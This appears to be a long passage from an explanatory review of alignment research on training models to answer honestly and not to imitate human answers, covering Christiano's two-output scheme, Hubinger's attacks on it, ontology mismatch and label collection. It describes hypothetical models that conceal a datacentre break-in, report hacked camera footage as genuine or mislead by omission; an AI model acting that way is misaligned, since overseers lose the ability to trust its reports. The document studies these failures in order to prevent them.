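Another reader asked whether the best solution would simply have θ₁ equal to θ₂, which would make the second stage pointless. Christiano answered that the last term rewards a first stage whose outputs are far apart but come back together when the rest of the model is improved. An honest output paired with an unfinished model of a person fits this description.

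The last term is also the hardest to compute. Taken literally, it requires a complete search over second stages for every first stage that training considers. Christiano hoped to avoid this by updating θ₁ and θ₂ in turn, because the best second stages should change only slowly as θ₁ changes. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fake pictures and another learns to spot them, rely on the same assumption. Developers train both a little at a time instead of retraining the detector from scratch each time the generator changes. Christiano also thought it might be enough to measure the saving near the path that training takes, instead of over every possible setting. He was fairly optimistic about the computation but more doubtful about the underlying idea.

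### Stopping gradients through the honest output

Training can also make the two outputs agree by damaging the world model. Suppose a room contains six chairs. The honest output is six, but the predicted output is two because the modelled person can't yet count properly. Training can close the gap by improving the model of the person, or by changing the world model so that the room appears empty. Even a poor model of a person would then give the same answer as the honest output.

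Training adjusts a network using gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the score. Christiano proposed stopping the gradients through the honest output when computing the disagreement *C*. Training would then treat the honest answer as a fixed target and only bring the predicted output closer to it. It would not reward emptying the room to make the honest answer easier to match.

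Christiano thought the scheme looked much more likely to work with this change, but the change made him very uneasy. The two-stage procedure defines a probability for every possible network, so one can ask which is most probable. Once the gradients stop at one output, training no longer corresponds to maximising any single score, and it is harder to predict where it will end up. He also didn't see how to make an equivalent change to the version that draws whole programs at random.

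### Hubinger's way of testing the scheme

Two months later, Hubinger analysed the scheme in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior and describes an honest model that should do well under it. The attacker then looks for an unwanted model that fits the training data and has a higher prior probability than the honest one. If the attacker finds one, the defender has to change the prior.

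Hubinger split the parameters more cleanly than Christiano had. In his version, the first stage contains both outputs and the whole world model except the part that represents people, and the second stage adds that part. If people account for 100 billion of the trillion bits, the first stage takes 900 billion + 11,000 bits and the second takes 100 billion − 10,000. The total is still *N* + 1,000.

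He also estimated the saving in a more convenient way. Under a simplicity prior, the simplest way of filling the hole that makes the outputs agree may account for most of the chance of agreement. If it takes *k* bits, the saving is then about *k* bits. It could be smaller, because other ways of reaching agreement add to the chance, but it can't be larger. Christiano conjectured that the error is never more than a constant factor, though nobody had proved this or estimated the factor. The honest model therefore ties with the human predictor only if

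bits in the translation ≈ bits in the simplest model of a person that makes the outputs agree.

Finally, Hubinger replaced the two answering outputs with one that answers and one that checks. The checking output gives "yes" or "no", and the procedure redraws the second stage until the check gives "yes" on every training question. This version is equivalent to the original, but it shows that the first stage can impose any condition on the second, and that doing so requires only the bits needed to write the condition down. In the honest model, the condition is that the translation match the person, but an unwanted model can impose a different one.

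### Splitting the bits

The tie holds only if choosing which parts of the network belong to which stage takes no extra bits. If marking out the hole for the people takes 3,000 bits, the honest model needs *N* + 4,000 bits and loses. Hubinger calls this the bit-splitting problem.

Christiano's objective penalises squared distances, so it favours splitting every change evenly between the two stages. If a parameter has to move by 2 in total, moving it in one stage gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while moving it by 1 in each stage gives only 1² + 1² = 2. This is why Christiano's calculation puts half the world model in the first stage. The honest model, however, needs an uneven split, with the people left for the second stage. If the penalty were proportional to the distance itself, it would be 2 either way, and the preference for even splits would disappear.

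Hubinger had no satisfactory solution but expected one to be possible. He suggested a network that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, so that each stage could use as much capacity as it needed. He didn't think this would be very difficult to build. Nobody knows whether the bias of real networks resembles the squared distance.

### Savings that overlap

In the next attack, the human predictor moves its whole world model into the second stage and uses the check to require logical consistency. The procedure then discards any world that contains a contradiction, such as one in which Alice is both on the train and at home. Since most randomly specified worlds contain contradictions, this condition saves the human predictor many bits while adding almost none.

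The defender can reply by building two conditions into the honest model, consistency and agreement between the translation and the person, but the savings from the two may overlap. In an invented example, consistency alone saves 5,000 bits and agreement alone saves 10,000, but together they save only 11,000. They share 4,000 bits because a consistent world already contains people who use some of their words correctly. The human predictor now needs *N* + 1,000 − 5,000 = *N* − 4,000 bits, while the honest model needs *N* + 11,000 − 11,000 = *N* bits, which is 4,000 more.

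Hubinger called this the composition problem. It arises because the procedure must specify the translation before checking anything for consistency, so the translation can't reuse what the consistency check reveals about language. He suggested running several rounds of conditions in sequence. If the consistency round came first, the translation in the example could reuse the 4,000 shared bits and would need only 6,000 new ones, so the tie would return. He hadn't fully worked out the idea, and he warned that the conditions could be extremely hard to implement in a neural network.

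### Getting the training data for free

A stronger version of the same attack relies on the check being run on the training set. Suppose every training example includes a video, and a good enough world model can predict the second half of each video from the first. The human predictor can use the check to require these predictions. The procedure then redraws the world model until it happens to predict every video in the training set, and almost none of what the human predictor knows counts against it.

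The honest model can add this demand to its own, but the agreement condition then saves little. A world model that predicts what people do and say on film must already model their English correctly. If this determines 9,900 of the 10,000 bits, the agreement condition saves only the last 100, and the honest model falls 9,900 bits behind.

Hubinger called this problem dataset conditioning and considered it essentially fatal to the original proposal. The prior is supposed to describe what is plausible before anyone looks at the data, but here the data have already influenced it.

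His most promising repair was also for this problem. The check would run over all possible inputs instead of the training set, and the data would be used only afterwards, to score the fit to the recorded answers. Requiring the world model to predict the second half of every possible video is hopeless, since most possible videos are nonsense. The human predictor would have to limit the requirement to realistic videos, and a test for realism might need as many bits as the world model itself. Developers could enforce the check by training a second network to search for inputs where the check fails.

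One short test for what is real might still work after this repair. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anybody with the matching public key can verify it. Suppose the training data include a public key and some documents signed with the matching private key. The human predictor could then apply the requirement of correct predictions only to documents that carry a valid signature. A short program can verify a signature, so the test takes few bits to specify.

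If the searching network can look at the training set, it can present the signed documents, and the second stage has to model whoever wrote them. Modelling the writers again settles much of the language before the agreement condition applies. Developers could prevent this by hiding the training set from the searching network. The network can't forge signatures, so it would never find a document to which the demand applies. But Hubinger doubted that developers could train such a network without letting it see any data.

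### Questions the person would not understand

Running the check over all inputs creates a new problem for the honest model. People answer the trusted questions correctly, but "all possible questions" also includes some they get wrong, such as why Alice is sending a man money, and some they can't answer, such as what a German phrase means when the labeller knows no German. Requiring agreement everywhere would force the honest output to repeat the wrong answers and to say "I don't know" whenever the person would.

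Hubinger therefore added an exception, so that the outputs have to agree only if the person should be able to understand the question and answer it correctly. If the exception instead applied whenever the person actually got the answer wrong, the condition would amount to "the outputs agree unless they disagree", and every model would satisfy it.

Specifying the exception also adds complexity. If it takes 2,000 bits to specify which questions a person should understand, the honest model ends up 2,000 bits behind. Specifying this without using the model of the person would take far more bits. Hubinger had no satisfactory answer, but he thought this was the open problem most likely to turn out not to be a real problem, because intuitively there should be a simple way to write the exception once a model of the person is available.

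### Worlds in which awkward events never happen

The event-avoidance problem is a more general version of the empty room. The first stage stays exactly as the defender intended, but the second stage fills in slightly altered people. Hubinger's example concerns people who live for a million years. It would take many bits to work out what such a person would say about anything, but few bits to alter the people in the model so that they never choose to live that long. The outputs then no longer have to agree about the lives of million-year-olds. Because the training data contain no such people, the altered model fits the data as well as the correct one, and it is simpler.

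The resulting model makes wrong predictions about the world. The scheme fails here because it damages the model's beliefs, so the honest output is mistaken even if it translates those beliefs perfectly.

Stopping the gradients through the honest output was supposed to prevent this. Hubinger expressed the change as a procedure that draws models at random, which Christiano had not managed to do. The procedure draws one set of parameters, then a second, and uses the first set wherever developers would stop a gradient. Parameters in the second set that simplify the world therefore don't help to satisfy the condition there. By his calculation, this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage over the shortcut. Some shortcuts might save enough bits to be favored anyway. He suspected that repeating the construction could make the factor as large as developers wanted, but he hadn't done the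 analysis. One step also requires drawing uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible with a neural network.

### A person with rocks for brains

The exception for questions that people wouldn't understand allows an attack that Hubinger considered basically fatal to the repaired scheme. The second stage can fill the hole with a person who understands nothing. The exception then covers every question, so the outputs never have to agree, and the check gives "yes" on every input. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

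Training would never select this person, because she can't answer anything and would do badly on the training data. But she still limits how many bits the condition can save, since the saving can't exceed the number of bits in the simplest person who passes the check. That number has fallen from 10,000, for somebody who speaks correct English, to perhaps 50, for somebody who knows nothing. The condition was supposed to offset the bits needed for the translation, but it saves at most 50, so the honest model needs at least 9,950 more bits than the human predictor, even if the exception itself adds none.

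Both ways of running the check therefore have a fatal problem. Running it on the training set leaks the data into the prior. Running it on all inputs requires an exception, and a person who understands nothing satisfies that exception.

Hubinger saw a possible solution. The exception only has to pick out, without referring to the model of the person, a reasonably large set of questions on which the two outputs should always match. It doesn't have to identify everything that a person should understand. Questions about "basic" facts might be enough, and he didn't think they would be very difficult to define simply.

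The vault example suggests that the definition may be harder to write than he expected. Whether there is a diamond in the room is a very basic fact, but a person looking at a doctored picture will get it wrong, and a check over all possible inputs includes doctored pictures. The definition would have to exclude questions on which somebody has deceived the person. Specifying those questions would be hard without describing what she can see and what she would conclude from it, which would reintroduce the model of the person.

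### What became of the scheme

Christiano warned from the start that hardly any of the specifics were likely to last. If the ideas turned out to be important, he expected to follow up with a simpler algorithm and working code. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021), he no longer thought his modified algorithm avoided the two pitfalls it was designed for, but he remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could.

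His other idea from this period, hiding information about people from the model, can't easily reinforce the two-output scheme. The scheme needs a model of people, because the agreement condition saves bits only by ruling out ways of specifying people. If developers successfully hid that information, the condition would have little left to rule out.

No published work appears to implement the two-output scheme, on language models or anything smaller. A modest test would not need questions and answers, because the same redrawing procedure should, in principle, be able to find two different simple rules that fit a training set, provided the rules agree only when the part of the network they share is right. Researchers could try it on an image classifier and see whether the two outputs learn different ways of recognising a dog. That would test whether the last term of the objective can be computed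 at all, which Christiano believed but didn't demonstrate.

In the two-output scheme, the human predictor gets no discount because its outputs agree whatever model of a person they are attached to, whereas a translation's outputs agree only if that model gets the language right. Christiano and colleagues kept this idea in the report on the vault, where they describe a similar algorithm that penalises a reporter if it works with many different predictors.

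## When an answer should depart from the human one

The two-output scheme requires its outputs to agree on the trusted questions and lets them differ elsewhere, but it doesn't specify where they *should* differ. A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* raised this problem with Hubinger and Christiano. The commenter agreed that some cases are clear, but saw no good general rule and no way to build a robust data set for a model to learn one from.

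Hubinger's analysis comes closest to a rule in its exception for questions that people wouldn't understand. But the exception only specifies where the outputs needn't match, not what the honest output should be in those cases. It also assumes that each question has an answer that a person could get right or wrong.

### Finding what is true and choosing what to say

"How many chairs are in this room?" is a closed question, because it fixes the form of its answer. To answer honestly, the model looks up one number and puts it into English. "How should I go about designing a chair?" is an open question. The world model may support thousands of true statements about joints, the price of oak and the height of people's knees, and an honest answer could include any of them.

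The commenter therefore separated deciding what is true from deciding which true thing to say. The second decision depends on what is relevant, useful or already taken for granted, which in turn depends on what the asker cares about. On this view, the same question and world model can lead to different honest answers, depending on what the answerer believes the asker values.

Suppose the world model supports 1,000 true statements about chairs and a helpful answer contains five of them. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose the five, all of them honest. If training requires the honest output to match a person's answer, it has to contain the same five statements she would choose. If all the choices start out equally likely, identifying hers takes about 43 bits of information about her for this one question, and the rules for translating statements into English don't provide that information.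 The commenter concluded that reliably picking the same answer as a person seems to require something equivalent to predicting her.

This also changes the bit count in the two-output scheme. Christiano assumed that the trusted questions are rich enough to determine correct English, which recovers the 10,000 bits of the translation. The commenter found this plausible for turning a single statement into a sentence, but not for turning a question and everything the model has deduced into an answer. Suppose the rules for choosing what to say take another 50,000 bits (an invented figure). If the trusted questions are all closed, agreement on them still recovers only 10,000 bits. The honest answerer is then 50,000 bits behind the human predictor, which gets those choices from its model of people.

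Predicting people in order to choose what to say is less dangerous than predicting their whole answers. A model could use its knowledge of the asker only to select from statements it believes, so it couldn't say that Alice is repaying a loan when it doesn't believe she is. It could still mislead by omission. A labeller who had never heard of the blackmailer might write about the sum and the date, and a model that copied her selection would report both correctly but leave out the threat. We want the model to choose what she would ask to hear if she knew what it knows, but labellers can give examples of that only when the facts come out later.

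### Which state disqualifies an answer

The commenter then imagined Alice as the person who supplies the answers. If someone is blackmailing her, we clearly don't trust what she says. But what if she is afraid, mildly anxious, unusually optimistic, slightly distracted, or thinking about one concept instead of another? The human predictor gives whatever answer she would give in that state. The commenter didn't know what the honest answerer should do, or what would count as the honest answer.

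One candidate rule is to answer as Alice would in her ordinary state. It fails because an unusual state is sometimes the right response to an unusual situation. In the commenter's terms, if a situation has some property *x* and Alice reacts in an unusual way *y*, the choice between her actual answer and her ordinary one depends on whether *y* is acceptable, or even required, for a reliable answer given *x*. Some invented cases show how this plays out:

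| Alice's state | A case where it spoils her answer | A case where it improves her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed | She says whatever the blackmailer wants | Hard to think of one |
| Afraid | She denies seeing an intruder who might come back | She smells gas and tells everyone to leave |
| Mildly anxious | She takes a harmless letter for a threat | She rereads a contract and finds a clause she had missed |
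| Slightly distracted | She overlooks a chair | She doesn't pick up a salesman's hints |

For closed questions, Alice's state matters less than the table suggests. The number of chairs doesn't depend on how she feels, and an honest answerer would take it from the world model. Her state matters there only because it affects which of her answers the developers should train on. But the right answer to a question like "Should I sell the house?" depends partly on what she wants, which her mood affects, so the developers can't choose which of her answers to train on by measuring how often she is right when anxious.

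Somebody then has to decide which states count. Suppose the developers ask Ben whether Alice was too anxious for her answer to stand, and train a model on his verdicts. The model might learn to judge Alice's state, or it might learn to predict Ben. These give different answers when Ben is tired or makes allowances for an old friend. If the developers ask Carol whether Ben's verdict was sound, they have the same problem with Carol. The commenter anticipated this regress, noting that deciding whether *y* is acceptable seems to raise the original problem again.

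The regress does little harm where people agree. Almost anyone who knew about the blackmail would reject Alice's answer, so predicting their verdict and judging honestly give the same result. The model must tell them about the blackmail, but whether someone is threatening Alice is a yes-or-no question, so the regress can stop there. With mild anxiety it has no natural end, because Carol is no better placed than Ben to say how much anxiety is too much.

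### Penalising only clear mistakes

Christiano replied that he would ask people whether one answer is much more wrong than another and train the model not to give definitely wrong answers, rather than use supervised learning to copy people's answers. He would relax the agreement condition in the same way, so that the honest output's answers only have to look plausible when the predicted output evaluates them.

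With this feedback, the model no longer has to find one person's choice among 8 trillion possible selections. If people would clearly reject nine in ten, the model may give any of the more than 800 billion that remain. The developers also don't have to draw a line between fear and mild anxiety. If anxious Alice and calm Alice would give slightly different advice about the house, people don't judge between them, and training doesn't push the model either way.

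The drawback is that inductive bias then decides more of what the model says. The human predictor rarely gives an answer that people would call definitely wrong, so it also avoids being penalised, unless some of the comparisons expose people's own mistakes. In a separate exchange, a reader pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting which wording a person would use requires a fairly good understanding of how she thinks. Christiano again proposed penalising only unambiguously worse answers, but said that this still had a lot of problems and that it wasn't obvious to him whether they could be solved.

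He also had a second suggestion: he thought developers could handle most questions about what is useful or tacitly assumed by building on the model's "raw" ability to report what it knows. For example, two debaters might argue about which of two chair designs is better, all things considered, and consult the model's honest answers to closed questions, such as whether oak splits when you drill near the end of a plank.

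The commenter accepted the softer constraints, but thought the debate moved much of the problem instead of solving it. "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" is a closed question, but answering it in general requires a full model of human values. A model trained to act as the judge would therefore probably predict human judgements, and it isn't clear what an honest judge would be. The commenter asked whether predicting the judge is at least a smaller problem than predicting the original answer, and the exchange ended there.

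There is a good case for having the model predict a judge's answer instead of the answer a person would give alone. A person answering alone may know nothing about the blackmailer, whereas a judge can learn of him from the honest output before she decides what matters. The model then predicts the judgement of somebody better informed, which is also what imitative generalisation aims for. The judge's values may still be confused, and a debater may present only the true facts that suit one side, though the opponent can ask for the others if it knows they exist. The larger weakness is that this requires an output that answers closed questions honestly, which none of the schemes so far can guarantee.

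Christiano wanted to work on the closed questions first for that reason. He agreed that open questions raised many problems, which would need both theory and experiments, but he saw more important problems that were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail. *truthful ai*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the same order for a different reason. Many of the questions people ask, such as those about science or local matters, aren't controversial, so a model can become much more accurate before anyone settles the disputed ones.

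### Relying on generalisation

Hubinger was more optimistic than Christiano that a good training procedure would handle the rest. He imagined training only on closed questions where the two outputs always agree. Once the developers were confident that they had the honest answerer, they could use it for many kinds of questions that would never appear in the training set. He acknowledged that gaining this confidence is the hard part.

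The commenter first objected that closed questions specify what to say, so a model could learn from them to find the truth perfectly without learning anything it could apply to choosing which truths to say. The commenter then withdrew this objection as mistaken, because a skill might still emerge from training data that don't teach it directly. The commenter still made the weaker claim that a model that generalised extremely well in this way would probably be doing something close to predicting people, because choosing well in general requires a full understanding of human values.

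The commenter also argued that facts and preferences might differ because physical law constrains the world so tightly that a model can learn a great deal from sparse data and apply it to new cases. The commenter knew of no similar constraint on preferences and guessed that none exists. A model that has learnt to report chairs and trains correctly might well report an unseen threat correctly too, but it's harder to see why that training would teach it whether Alice would rather hear about the threat tonight or tomorrow.

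Hubinger's reply therefore applies to a wide range of closed questions. A closed question can cover the blackmailer, the doctored camera or the subtle fault in a piece of code, if somebody thinks to ask it. For open questions, the model would also need a standard for what matters, and the obvious source is the people in its world model. But their preferences are mixed with their misunderstandings, just as their vocabulary is.

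### The datacentre

A reader of Christiano's May 2021 proposal made the more basic objection that he had given no way to tell a "real" answer from a "fake" one. The reader doubted that real answers exist, and thought answers are only more or less useful for some purpose. The reader also argued that because people set up the training, any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. On this view, the two models differ only in how directly they imitate people.

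Christiano answered with the example of a model that outputs "No one entered the datacenter" when, according to its own world model, someone entered, took control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and altered them to remove every trace. He would call this answer wrong. When such an answer is a critical part of a story about catastrophic failure, he looks for the reason it was wrong, such as the model imitating human answers, and then for a training method that avoids that problem.

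For him, the fundamental things are training algorithms, which anyone can run, and stories about how those algorithms lead to bad consequences, which anyone can recognise as predictions. Other concepts, including "wrong", are heuristics for finding failures or fixes, and researchers can come to share them by working through concrete cases. He compared this to mathematics, where people start from a shared sense of what a valid proof is and build shared intuitions on it.

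The reader replied with a milder case, in which someone with permission entered the datacentre. If the question is about a security breach, "no one entered" may reasonably mean that no unauthorised person did. A strict translator that reported every cleaner's entry would be less useful. The reader accepted that the distinction could screen out obviously wrong answers, but thought it insufficient for alignment because so many categories are ambiguous.

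A follow-up question separates these two cases fairly well. If asked "Did anyone with a pass go in?", a model that had only interpreted "no one" sensibly would say yes. A model that predicts human answers would keep denying the break-in however you phrased the question, because people who had seen only the altered logs would deny it too. So one sign that an answer conceals something is that no further closed question reveals it. This test works without a settled meaning for "no one", but it doesn't define honesty or help somebody who never thinks to ask. A third participant in the exchange suggested that "honestly" could mean "appropriately", to the best of the model's knowledge. That fits the example of the cleaner but reopens the question of what is appropriate.

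For some questions, the correct answer is a person's reaction. Another reader gave the example "Is this good art?", which nobody can answer without knowing who is responding. An honest model should answer such a question by predicting the person's reaction, so agreeing with her doesn't indicate an error. The same reader thought that modelling people is valuable for any AI that has to interact with them, even where they are absolutely wrong.

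These questions can also leave unclear which of two predictions the person wants. Suppose Alice asks whether she will like a flat, and the model knows that the walls are damp. It predicts that she will like the flat when she sees it but dislike it by November. Either prediction would be honest, but giving only her first reaction would be a poor answer. Reporting both may be enough, and the model can do this whenever it can foresee how a reaction would change and describe the change briefly.

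### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Even a closed question is hard to answer honestly if the AI lacks a concept such as "tree" or "diamond". In his formal account of this mismatch, Christiano describes a person's world model as a set *S* of possible histories of events, a probability distribution *P* over them, and a rule *O* that gives the observations each history would produce, such as a video. A function called Answer turns a question and a distribution over histories into words. An idealised person who sees the observations ω and hears the question *q* gives

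HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω)).

She finds the histories *s* that could have produced what she saw, weighs them by how likely she thought they were, and answers from the result. The AI has its own histories *S′*, distribution *P′* and observation rule *O′*. What we want from it is

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = ω))),

where *c* translates the AI's histories into human ones. The AI works out what happened in its own terms, translates the result, and then answers.

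Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a cat is in a room, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the room is empty and somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. When she sees a cat on the screen, she puts the probability of a real one at 0.5 ÷ 0.5001, or 99.98 per cent. But the footage also contains signs of the hack that only the AI can interpret, and they make it nearly certain that the room is empty. If the question is whether a cat is in the room, HumanAnswer is "yes" and IntendedAnswer is "no". The failure gets worse if people choose plans by how safe things look, because hacked sensors can show more security than anything real could achieve.

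HumanAnswer describes an ideal reasoner, so it already departs from what real people say whenever they reason badly. Christiano and colleagues later strengthened the example by letting the model reason as well as it can about the concepts in the human world model, instead of copying people's mediocre inference. Such a model might notice a sixth chair from a reflection in a window that a labeller would miss, and still report the cat. A model that often departs from human answers, even correctly, therefore isn't necessarily honest.

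IntendedAnswer is also limited, because *c* discards information. If the AI's world model includes bacteria and the human one doesn't, the translation can show only that Alice is sick, and her symptoms will look like noise. Tiny machines that people have no concept of could be steering events while the translated history shows people in control. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, but after more thought he considered it probably manageable. Events that people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people can understand. Suppose the machines bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that they eventually choose to make more paperclips. If 600 of 1,000 events that should be 50/50 turn out in favour of paperclips, the odds against this happening by chance are more than a billion to one, and the AI can report the pattern without explaining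 the machines.

Christiano was more worried that training wouldn't find *c*. The indirect route, through what a camera would show, uses two world models that the AI may need anyway, whereas *c* is extra to learn and may be complicated. The two-output scheme doesn't obviously help, because the unwanted model can also save bits by requiring that the human and AI world models describe the same world. He thought this argument was shaky and wanted to test it on specific examples.

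He also considered a test based on continuity. The intended translation translates a hacked camera as a hacked camera. The indirect one translates a perfect hack as "there is a cat", but a slightly worse hack, with a visible glitch, as "something is wrong with the camera", so two nearly identical situations get very different descriptions. Developers might penalise such jumps, but they would need to know which of the AI's states are close to each other, and he couldn't find a way to tell without relying on the human world model again.

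### A wall that only looks solid

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, studies the problem in a world whose rules are completely known. The Game of Life is a grid of live or dead cells, and a simple rule about neighbouring cells determines every step. The study is a thought experiment with no trained model, and its page is marked as incomplete.

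The human observer sees a region of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells only as a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Each number counts the live cells in a block of 10⁷ by 10⁷, and a new picture arrives every 10⁸ steps. From these counts the observer infers three kinds of thing: still life, which doesn't change; soup, which churns unpredictably; and gliders, small patterns of five cells that travel diagonally. The observer has rough rules for how these behave. For example, soup sometimes grows or emits a glider, and it turns still life into soup on contact.

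Developers train a model on questions such as "Will this area be soup or still in 100 frames?", which people answer in hindsight. The observer's rules don't predict well enough to answer these in advance, so the model learns the real rules of the game, but it still has to answer in terms of soup and still life. The worrying model simulates the true board, adds up the live cells in each block, and infers from the counts what an observer would think the area is.

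This goes wrong if some kind of soup can regulate its own cell counts, because it then looks exactly like still life and the model calls it still. In the study's example of the harm this can do, the observer sends a glider through an area to test whether it contains any cells. If the glider comes out, the area was empty. The observer protects the glider with thick walls of still life, but an adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, slips through and changes the glider's position. The observer thinks the walls are intact and trusts the result. The glider stands for people deliberating in a room they believe to be sealed.

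One way to train the intended translation is to require that translating a state and then predicting with the human rules gives the same result as predicting with the real rules and then translating. But a translation that turns every state into an empty board passes this test perfectly, because an empty board stays empty. More generally, this kind of training favours the most predictable parts of the human world model, whether or not they describe what is going on.

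The example also raises a problem for Christiano's plan to penalise only clearly worse answers. Some patterns, called glider guns, fire gliders indefinitely. The observer lacks this concept and sees only soup that occasionally emits a glider. If the AI correctly says that a billion gliders are about to come out of one patch of soup, the observer gives this a probability of almost zero. A person comparing that answer with "a few gliders, perhaps" could be confident that the true answer is wrong. So the plan is safe only if people withhold judgement when their own understanding might be at fault, and the observer here has no reason to suspect that it is.

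According to the page itself, the report on the vault made it obsolete. In that report, ARC calls the mismatch of concepts "ontology identification" and treats it as a crucial part of the problem. ARC arrives at this problem by working through a series of strategies for building richer training data, and argues that none is enough.

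## Why examples that teach the departure are hard to collect

Developers could try to teach a model to mention the blackmailer by training it on correctly labelled cases of blackmail. They could hire actors to stage a few, so that they know what happened, and penalise the model whenever it repeats what an uninformed onlooker would say. But a model that predicts what the developers would say would score perfectly on these cases and still miss blackmail that fools the developers.

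### Three requirements

A data set that teaches the right departures must meet three requirements. The labels must be correct, because a mistake that the model can foresee favours the human predictor. Some questions must be ones that people ordinarily get wrong, because otherwise the human predictor fits every label. The examples must also be varied enough to settle what the words mean. If every example of "blackmail" is a staged scene with a threatening letter, the model might learn a concept too narrow to cover Alice's payments.

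The first two requirements conflict. Developers can be sure of a label only if some process has found the right answer, such as an investigation, a second look at the footage or a committee with software. A model that predicts the result of this process fits every example, including those where an ordinary person would be wrong. The developers can't knowingly add a case where their best process fails, because they would need a better process to discover the failure. They may add one by accident, but its label will then be wrong, and training on it will favour the model that predicts the process.

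It is also hard to collect examples that are both correct and varied, because the questions people can answer most confidently tend to be narrow ones about simple situations. The commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* who argued with Hubinger about open questions had trouble imagining data that were surely right and also taught a model which true things to say.

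### Better labellers

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid the first conflict by improving the labeller. In their vault example, they begin with a person who operates the vault's machinery and tries to fool others watching through the camera. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them and concludes that the picture is genuine. If the operator supplies the label, it is correct even though the observer was fooled.

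This rules out a model that predicts the observer, but not one that reasons as well as it can with human concepts. Such a model can check all 100 weaknesses, so it reports the operator's trick. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The developers could next use AI assistants to help people learn about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work well, but they object to the amount of computation required. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain to a person why a protein folds as it does. If the vault's AI learns only to predict, it may know things that the assistants can't teach anyone with the same amount of computation.

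Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching directly for the background knowledge that makes people's predictions best. But the best explanation may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopt it could then predict the camera's picture but couldn't label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe. After a few years of study, we might recognise ourselves in it, and the right translation might seem obvious. Developers training a model don't have those years, and someone still has to explain how people would recognise the right translation.

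Each improvement gives correct labels for harder cases, so the remaining failures become rarer and stranger. None of the improvements works in the worst case, which is the standard Christiano and colleagues set, but they are still useful in practice because a predictor of a very good labeller would be wrong much less often than a predictor of a tired one.

### A simple process and a careful one

The second step of Christiano's May 2021 proposal builds on the two-output scheme, which at best leaves the honest answerer and the human predictor tied. It uses two labelling processes at once to try to break the tie.

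In the simple process, a person in the world answers a question about what is happening there. In the careful process, developers collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then do their best to work out the right answer, perhaps with AI help. They can also apply the careful process to imaginary situations that a model generates.

They then build two data sets. The small one contains questions that they believe the simple process answers correctly. The large one contains all of these, plus some questions that the simple process got wrong and the careful process corrected. Christiano suggests about one correction for every ten questions in the small set, or 10,000 corrections for a small set of 100,000 questions.

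The network's two outputs have to agree on the small set. The first output, which the developers intend to use, also has to match the labels in the large set. The corrections therefore penalise the first output if it predicts the simple process, while the second output can still predict it.

When a reader asked how the two processes should fit together on the small set, Christiano answered that the careful process would label each question independently, and the developers would keep only the questions where the two labels were the same. The match has to be exact, because if the labels differed in some predictable detail, a model could score better by predicting that detail.

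### The nine pairings

Each of the two outputs could predict the simple process, predict the careful process, or answer honestly, which gives nine pairs. For illustration, Christiano supposes that these three behaviours take 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 bits to specify. The total for a pair is the *N* bits of the world model, plus the bits for both outputs, minus the bits saved by the agreement condition. In the table, *s* is the saving when one output predicts the careful process and the other predicts the simple one.

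| First output | Second output: simple | Second output: careful | Second output: honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Doesn't fit the corrections | Doesn't fit the corrections | Doesn't fit the corrections |
| Careful | *N* + 3,000 − *s* | *N* + 2,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Honest | *N* + 1,000 | *N* + 2,000 | *N* + 10,000 |

The pair Christiano hopes for, (honest, simple), takes 11,000 bits for its outputs and gets 10,000 back, because a world model picked at random would almost never contain people whose answers match correct English. The pair (honest, careful) takes 12,000 bits and gets the same 10,000 back. Two honest outputs take 10,000 bits, since a second copy adds almost none, but they get nothing back because they agree whatever the people in the world model are like. A reader of *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* compares this to doors: you learn much more from seeing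 a door with a complicated lock open, which requires the right key, than from seeing an unlocked door open, which almost any push can do.

Christiano doesn't give a total for the pair (careful, simple). He writes that it takes at least 2,000 bits, and that training will avoid it as long as the two outputs agree with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under a random world model. A probability of exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ saves 1,000 bits. With his figure of 2,000, the total would be *N* + 1,000, the same as for (honest, simple), so the probability has to be higher than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the honest pair to have the lower total.

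However, 2,000 bits is right only if the simple output needs no extra bits once the careful one is specified. For the other pairs with two different outputs, Christiano adds the figures, which would give 3,000 bits here. The honest pair would then be favoured whenever the saving is below 2,000 bits, so his condition is stricter than his own figures require.

The bad pair can at most tie with the honest one, at *N* + 1,000 bits. The second stage of the procedure can always produce agreement by building the careful process's corrections into the modelled person. That takes about 2,000 bits if the two outputs share nothing, or 1,000 if the careful output is the simple one plus 1,000 bits of corrections. The saving can't be larger than this, and Christiano expects it to be much smaller because the careful process usually confirms the simple one. If the saving is 200 bits, the bad pair's total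 is between *N* + 1,800 and *N* + 2,800.

### What the calculation assumes

Christiano calls his assumptions "somewhat-heroic". For (honest, simple) to come out ahead, all of the following have to hold:

- The honest output agrees with every label in both data sets, so the careful process never makes a mistake that the model can foresee.
- Predicting the careful process takes more bits than predicting the simple one, even for a network that already has an honest output.
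- The small set is rich enough for agreement on it to recover all 10,000 bits of the translation.
- Agreement between the careful and simple outputs on the small set is fairly unsurprising.
- No fourth kind of output does better than these three.

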